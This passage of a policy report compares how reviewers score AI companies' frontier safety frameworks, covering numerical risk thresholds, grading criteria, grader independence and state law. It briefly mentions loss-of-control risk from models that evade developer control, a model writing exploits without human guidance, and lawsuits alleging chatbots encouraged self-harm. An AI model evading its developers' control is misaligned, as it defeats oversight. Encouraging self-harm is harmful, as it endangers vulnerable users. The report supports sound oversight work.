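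The uncertainty does matter once the developer adds safeguards. If restrictions cut attackers' access to 2%, the added harm would be between about $270 million and $2.7 billion, and the developer could not tell whether it had met the limit. The developer could narrow the range by collecting better data on how often attackers get past identity checks and monitoring.

For a catastrophic biological attack, the ranges are likely to be wider and the limits are much lower. An expert panel might reasonably conclude that a risk is closer to one in 100 than to one in 10,000, but it is hard to imagine evidence that would let the panel distinguish one in 100,000 from one in 2 million, the two limits that HSE's criterion gives for 1,000 deaths. At present, a numerical limit is therefore more useful for identifying a risk that is clearly too high than for showing that a model is safe enough. A developer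 that adopted one would have to decide in advance what to do when the range of estimates includes the limit, as it usually will for the most severe harms.

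## How outside reviewers have scored the policies

Outside reviewers have rated developers' risk policies since 2024 and given them low marks. They mostly agree that Anthropic and OpenAI have the best frameworks. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked twelve companies for a risk tolerance that put numbers on both severity and probability, and every company scored zero.

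### How the reviewers work

Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, whose proposal for pairing risk and control indicators is described above. SaferAI first rated the companies in October 2024, using everything they had published, and judged risk management at the leading laboratories "very weak" (Chow, 2024, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*). It now scores only the frameworks, because they are formal commitments and because companies differ widely in how much else they publish.

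The researchers adapted 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers gave the first scores, two others checked them, and the group published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

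For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June 2026. Only four indicators concern frameworks, including one on whether a company turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages the experts' grades for frameworks as a whole. It therefore publishes a grade for each company's framework but not one for risk tolerance alone.

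METR compares the policies without scoring them. In the December 2025 version, it lists nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. It quotes the relevant passages from twelve policies and counts how many include each element.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024), proposes a way to grade frameworks from A to F but does not grade any. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators. The criteria include credibility, meaning how likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it, and robustness, which covers safety margins and backup measures in case a test or safeguard fails. The grades could come from a survey of outside researchers, a Delphi study or an audit with access to confidential information.

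### Scores on risk tolerance

The table compares the five companies that have a framework and appear in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* and SaferAI's study. The earlier grades come from the index's July and December 2025 editions.

| Company | Index grade for framework, July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Stelling and colleagues, setting a risk tolerance |
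|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- | 34% | 7% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | 33% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C | 20% | 4% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | 21% | 22% |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D | 16% | 13% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead overall in both assessments, and xAI comes last of these five in the newest index and in SaferAI's study. Graders disagree mainly about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of companies' wider safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues explain that they reward explicit promises in the framework, and that Google DeepMind's is full of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other graders also count research and reports on individual models.

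The companies rank quite differently on risk tolerance than they do overall. Meta comes first with 22%, while Anthropic, first overall, comes fourth of the five. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, so the scores don't cover the 2026 rewrite.

Meta leads because it describes in words, for each danger, the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. It scored 75% on this criterion. OpenAI scored 50% for its definition of severe harm, and xAI also scored 50%. xAI's August 2025 framework gave severity figures of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. California's bill had nearly the same figures in July 2025. xAI lost marks because it set no tolerance for loss of control.

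Google DeepMind scored 10%. Its thresholds refer to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but it defines neither part of the phrase. It also declines to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models, which it calls exploratory.

No company scored above 10% for attaching a probability to a described scenario. None described a real process for choosing its risk tolerance, such as consulting the public or a regulator. Google DeepMind got 10% on that criterion for saying that it draws on research and industry forums.

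### Whether a bad number would score well

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, and that a company could therefore earn marks for a threshold set far too high. Their published weights show how much this matters for risk tolerance.

Defining a risk tolerance is worth 7 points out of 100, split equally among a description in words, a probability for each danger, and a full combination of numerical severity and probability. On a literal reading of the criteria, a developer could earn all 7 points by announcing that it would accept a one in ten chance every year of a disaster that killed a million people, whatever the cause. Hardly anyone would think that acceptable. A developer that carefully described unacceptable disasters, but only in words, would earn at most about 2.3 points.

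The reckless developer would lose few points elsewhere. It would lose less than 0.9 points for failing to explain why its tolerance was so much higher than those in other industries. Another 3.25 points depend on showing that safeguards keep risk below the tolerance, which is easier when the tolerance is so high.

On this item, a poor but precise criterion can score higher than a careful verbal one. Precision wouldn't make up for a weak framework, since the remaining 93 points depend on other things, but it could change the order at the top. OpenAI could rise from 33% to about 37% and overtake Anthropic if it added a probability, however high, to its severity figure for every danger.

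SaferAI gives some numerical thresholds more credit than others, however. It gave xAI only 10% for numerical capability thresholds, based on test-score limits whose weak connection to catastrophe is discussed above. OpenAI got 25%, partly for a threshold on AI self-improvement. A model crosses that threshold if it delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

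xAI did better in an earlier round of scoring. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025) gives five companies' scores on SaferAI's criteria. xAI got 57% for setting a risk tolerance, compared with 24% for Meta and 3% for Google DeepMind, and was the only one to get any credit for combining severity and probability. The institute's panel was apparently less impressed, since it gave all three companies' frameworks a D+ that month. xAI replaced its draft framework in August and scored 13% in SaferAI's later study.

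That draft is also a good reason to reward precision. According to Stelling and colleagues, it contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version left those thresholds out. Because xAI had published them, outsiders could see that the model had exceeded them and that xAI had then removed them. Nobody could have shown either if the draft had said only that xAI would avoid "unacceptable" cyber capabilities.

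The rubric by Alaga and colleagues would deal better with a recklessly high risk threshold. To judge credibility, graders look for a plausible causal path from the framework to acceptable risk, evidence for that path, and agreement among experts. A threshold that accepted a one in ten chance of a million deaths would presumably fail, while a well-argued threshold stated in words could get an A. But the rubric is harder to apply consistently. Alaga and colleagues concede that graders may struggle to tell its six grades apart and that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively.

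It is probably best to ask first whether an outsider could tell if the company had broken its threshold, and then whether the threshold is any good. SaferAI mostly answers the first question, and the rubric mostly addresses the second.

### Promises that exist and promises that bind

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. But when SaferAI scored companies on whether they clearly commit to stopping if safeguards fall short, none received more than 50%.

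OpenAI and xAI both scored 50% for very different promises. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical threshold, while xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable". Stelling and colleagues themselves call xAI's wording heavily hedged, so xAI's score looks too generous.

OpenAI's framework guarantees very little protection against misuse below the Critical threshold. It describes the security measures for High models in some detail, but it lists only "potential safeguards" against misuse by customers, along with potential ways of testing them, and doesn't commit to any particular one. OpenAI's leaders can also make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, although the board may reverse them. OpenAI could therefore release a High model with none of the listed misuse safeguards, without breaking its commitments,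 if its leaders judged that some other measure was sufficient.

The Future of Life Institute's panel recommended that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside, and remove its leadership's power to override the advisory group. OpenAI has some reason to keep its choice of safeguards flexible, because a safeguard named in 2025 might be useless against the attacks of 2027. But a company with that flexibility could still commit to a result, such as a maximum share of attacks that succeed. SaferAI scored companies on commitments of that kind, and none scored above 10%.

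Some thresholds have become vaguer over time. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI changed many instances of "would" to "may" between its February and August 2025 versions. Stelling and colleagues note that such edits may reflect learning and that practice inside the company may not have changed, but neither company explained its edits clearly. The researchers contrast this with Anthropic, which published long explanations when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

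The index's panel was harsher about that decision. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel recommended that Anthropic reverse it and replace its thresholds in words with numerical ones tied to risk. Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ in December, according to the Future of Life Institute, to B- in July. Panel members had also praised its detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. A single letter for the whole framework can go up while the promise that matters most to some readers gets weaker, which is a good reason to read the comments as well as the grade. (Williams and Freund's review of the same change gives no grade at all.)

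### How independent the graders are

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and says so in its study. G42 came third of the twelve, with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The study's criteria come from a framework that SaferAI's own staff proposed, so a high score partly measures agreement with SaferAI. A company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally do well on those criteria, so G42's score doesn't prove favouritism.

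The graders also share people and material. SaferAI supplied the index with its indicators for frameworks and the evidence behind them, though the panel does its own scoring. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies should sort systems in advance into categories of expected harm. The memo's authors included three SaferAI researchers; Schuett, who helped write the grading rubric; and Robert Trager, who joined the index's panel in 2026. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute pointed out that SaferAI's new ratings, like its own index, put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. That agreement would be stronger evidence if the two organizations had worked separately.

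The institute says it chose panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the institute as a long-standing advocate of aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and notes that several panel members share its concerns. One is Stuart Russell, who has proposed a strict limit on extinction risk. Another is Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, which sponsored California's SB 53. METR is also an involved party, since it introduced the idea of these policies and reviews companies' safety work.

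The scores may still be correct. SaferAI's are the easiest to check because anyone can compare its reasoning with the framework's text. The index is harder to check because the institute keeps individual panel members' grades confidential.

### Whether the reviewers look at the right harms

Cohere came last in SaferAI's study, with 8%. One reason is that its framework leaves out radiological and nuclear threats and self-replicating models, which other developers treat as some of the most severe risks. Cohere excludes them because it finds studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Its framework focuses on dangers such as malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

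Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 10% for explaining its decision to leave out some risks. They object that it doesn't say how it reached the decision or what evidence would change it. But Cohere got the highest score of any company, 75%, for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. A company that takes likelihood seriously and leaves out an exotic catastrophe as too speculative will lose marks under criteria that reward covering it.

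Cohere is right that the evidence on likelihood is poor, as the very wide ranges in published estimates show. But the risk could still be large, so the sensible response is to investigate, and a company that leaves the risk out of its policy has no stated reason to investigate it.

The charge of speculation has also become weaker for cyberattacks, where there is now evidence of what a model can do, though not of a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working exploits without human guidance, at a cost that could be under $50 a run.

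A second criticism is that the focus on mass casualties diverts attention from people whom AI is already harming. One member of the index's own panel found the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities too narrow and "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before their relatives' suicides. If a court agreed, a model would have contributed to each death, but no case would come near a severity threshold of 50 people in one incident, let alone thousands.

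Supporters of high thresholds can fairly answer that these families can seek compensation in court, whereas nobody could compensate the victims of a pandemic. They can also answer that a company can work on both kinds of harm, but that depends on staff and money, and OpenAI said it set a high bar to concentrate attention on the largest risks. It would be reasonable to ask a developer that publishes a severity threshold which team deals with the deaths below it.

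The index partly avoids the problem by grading current harms separately. Anthropic got a B- and xAI got an F. The institute accepts that these grades rely heavily on standard tests and probably understate the harm.

### Verification

California's SB 53 turned the frameworks into legal obligations, but it has no systematic way to verify that companies follow them. Enforcement therefore depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the law a good first step that would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. The group also points out that a company could comply while saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant.

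Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned, which used the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can distort public understanding despite the available evidence. The group also quotes Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

This is a serious objection to relying on a severity figure in a transparency law. The figure determines which risks a company must write about, but readers must rely on the company's own estimate of how large those risks are. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would partly address this objection by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors.

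Private graders rely on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. SaferAI takes the frameworks at face value, though it notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model after promising to share its test results. All twelve companies also scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

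The law may encourage the vagueness that reviewers complain about. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and "we may consider a pause" is much harder to break than "we will pause if more than 1% of attacks succeed". SaferAI scores firm promises higher than hedged ones, so a company that wants a good score has to accept a greater risk of being fined. Most companies probably care more about avoiding a fine than about their rating. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would reduce this conflict, because a company could no longer lower its risk by promising less.

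### What the companies did in response

Mistral, which came last in the 2026 index, told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It said that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can add the safeguards they need, and that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The point about deployment safeguards is fair, but it doesn't explain the F for Mistral's framework, which the company promised in Seoul to publish and, according to the index, has not published. Meta also publishes weights, and it has a framework.

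Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey for the 2026 edition: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. For the first time since the first edition, xAI did not submit a response. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that the response rate "shows that they care". He is not a neutral judge of his own organisation's influence, and filling in a survey is much easier for a company than changing a threshold.

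Meta offers the most plausible example of a change prompted by criticism. SaferAI listed the absence of loss-of-control risks among the weaknesses of Meta's 2025 framework. Meta added them in 2026, and its grade in the index rose from D+ to C-. Meta may have had other reasons for adding them, such as California's law, which covers models that evade their developer's control.

Reviewers have not succeeded in getting companies to quantify their thresholds. The 2026 panel asked Anthropic for quantitative thresholds and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable ones. The institute notes that the lack of quantitative thresholds has been a weakness since earlier editions.
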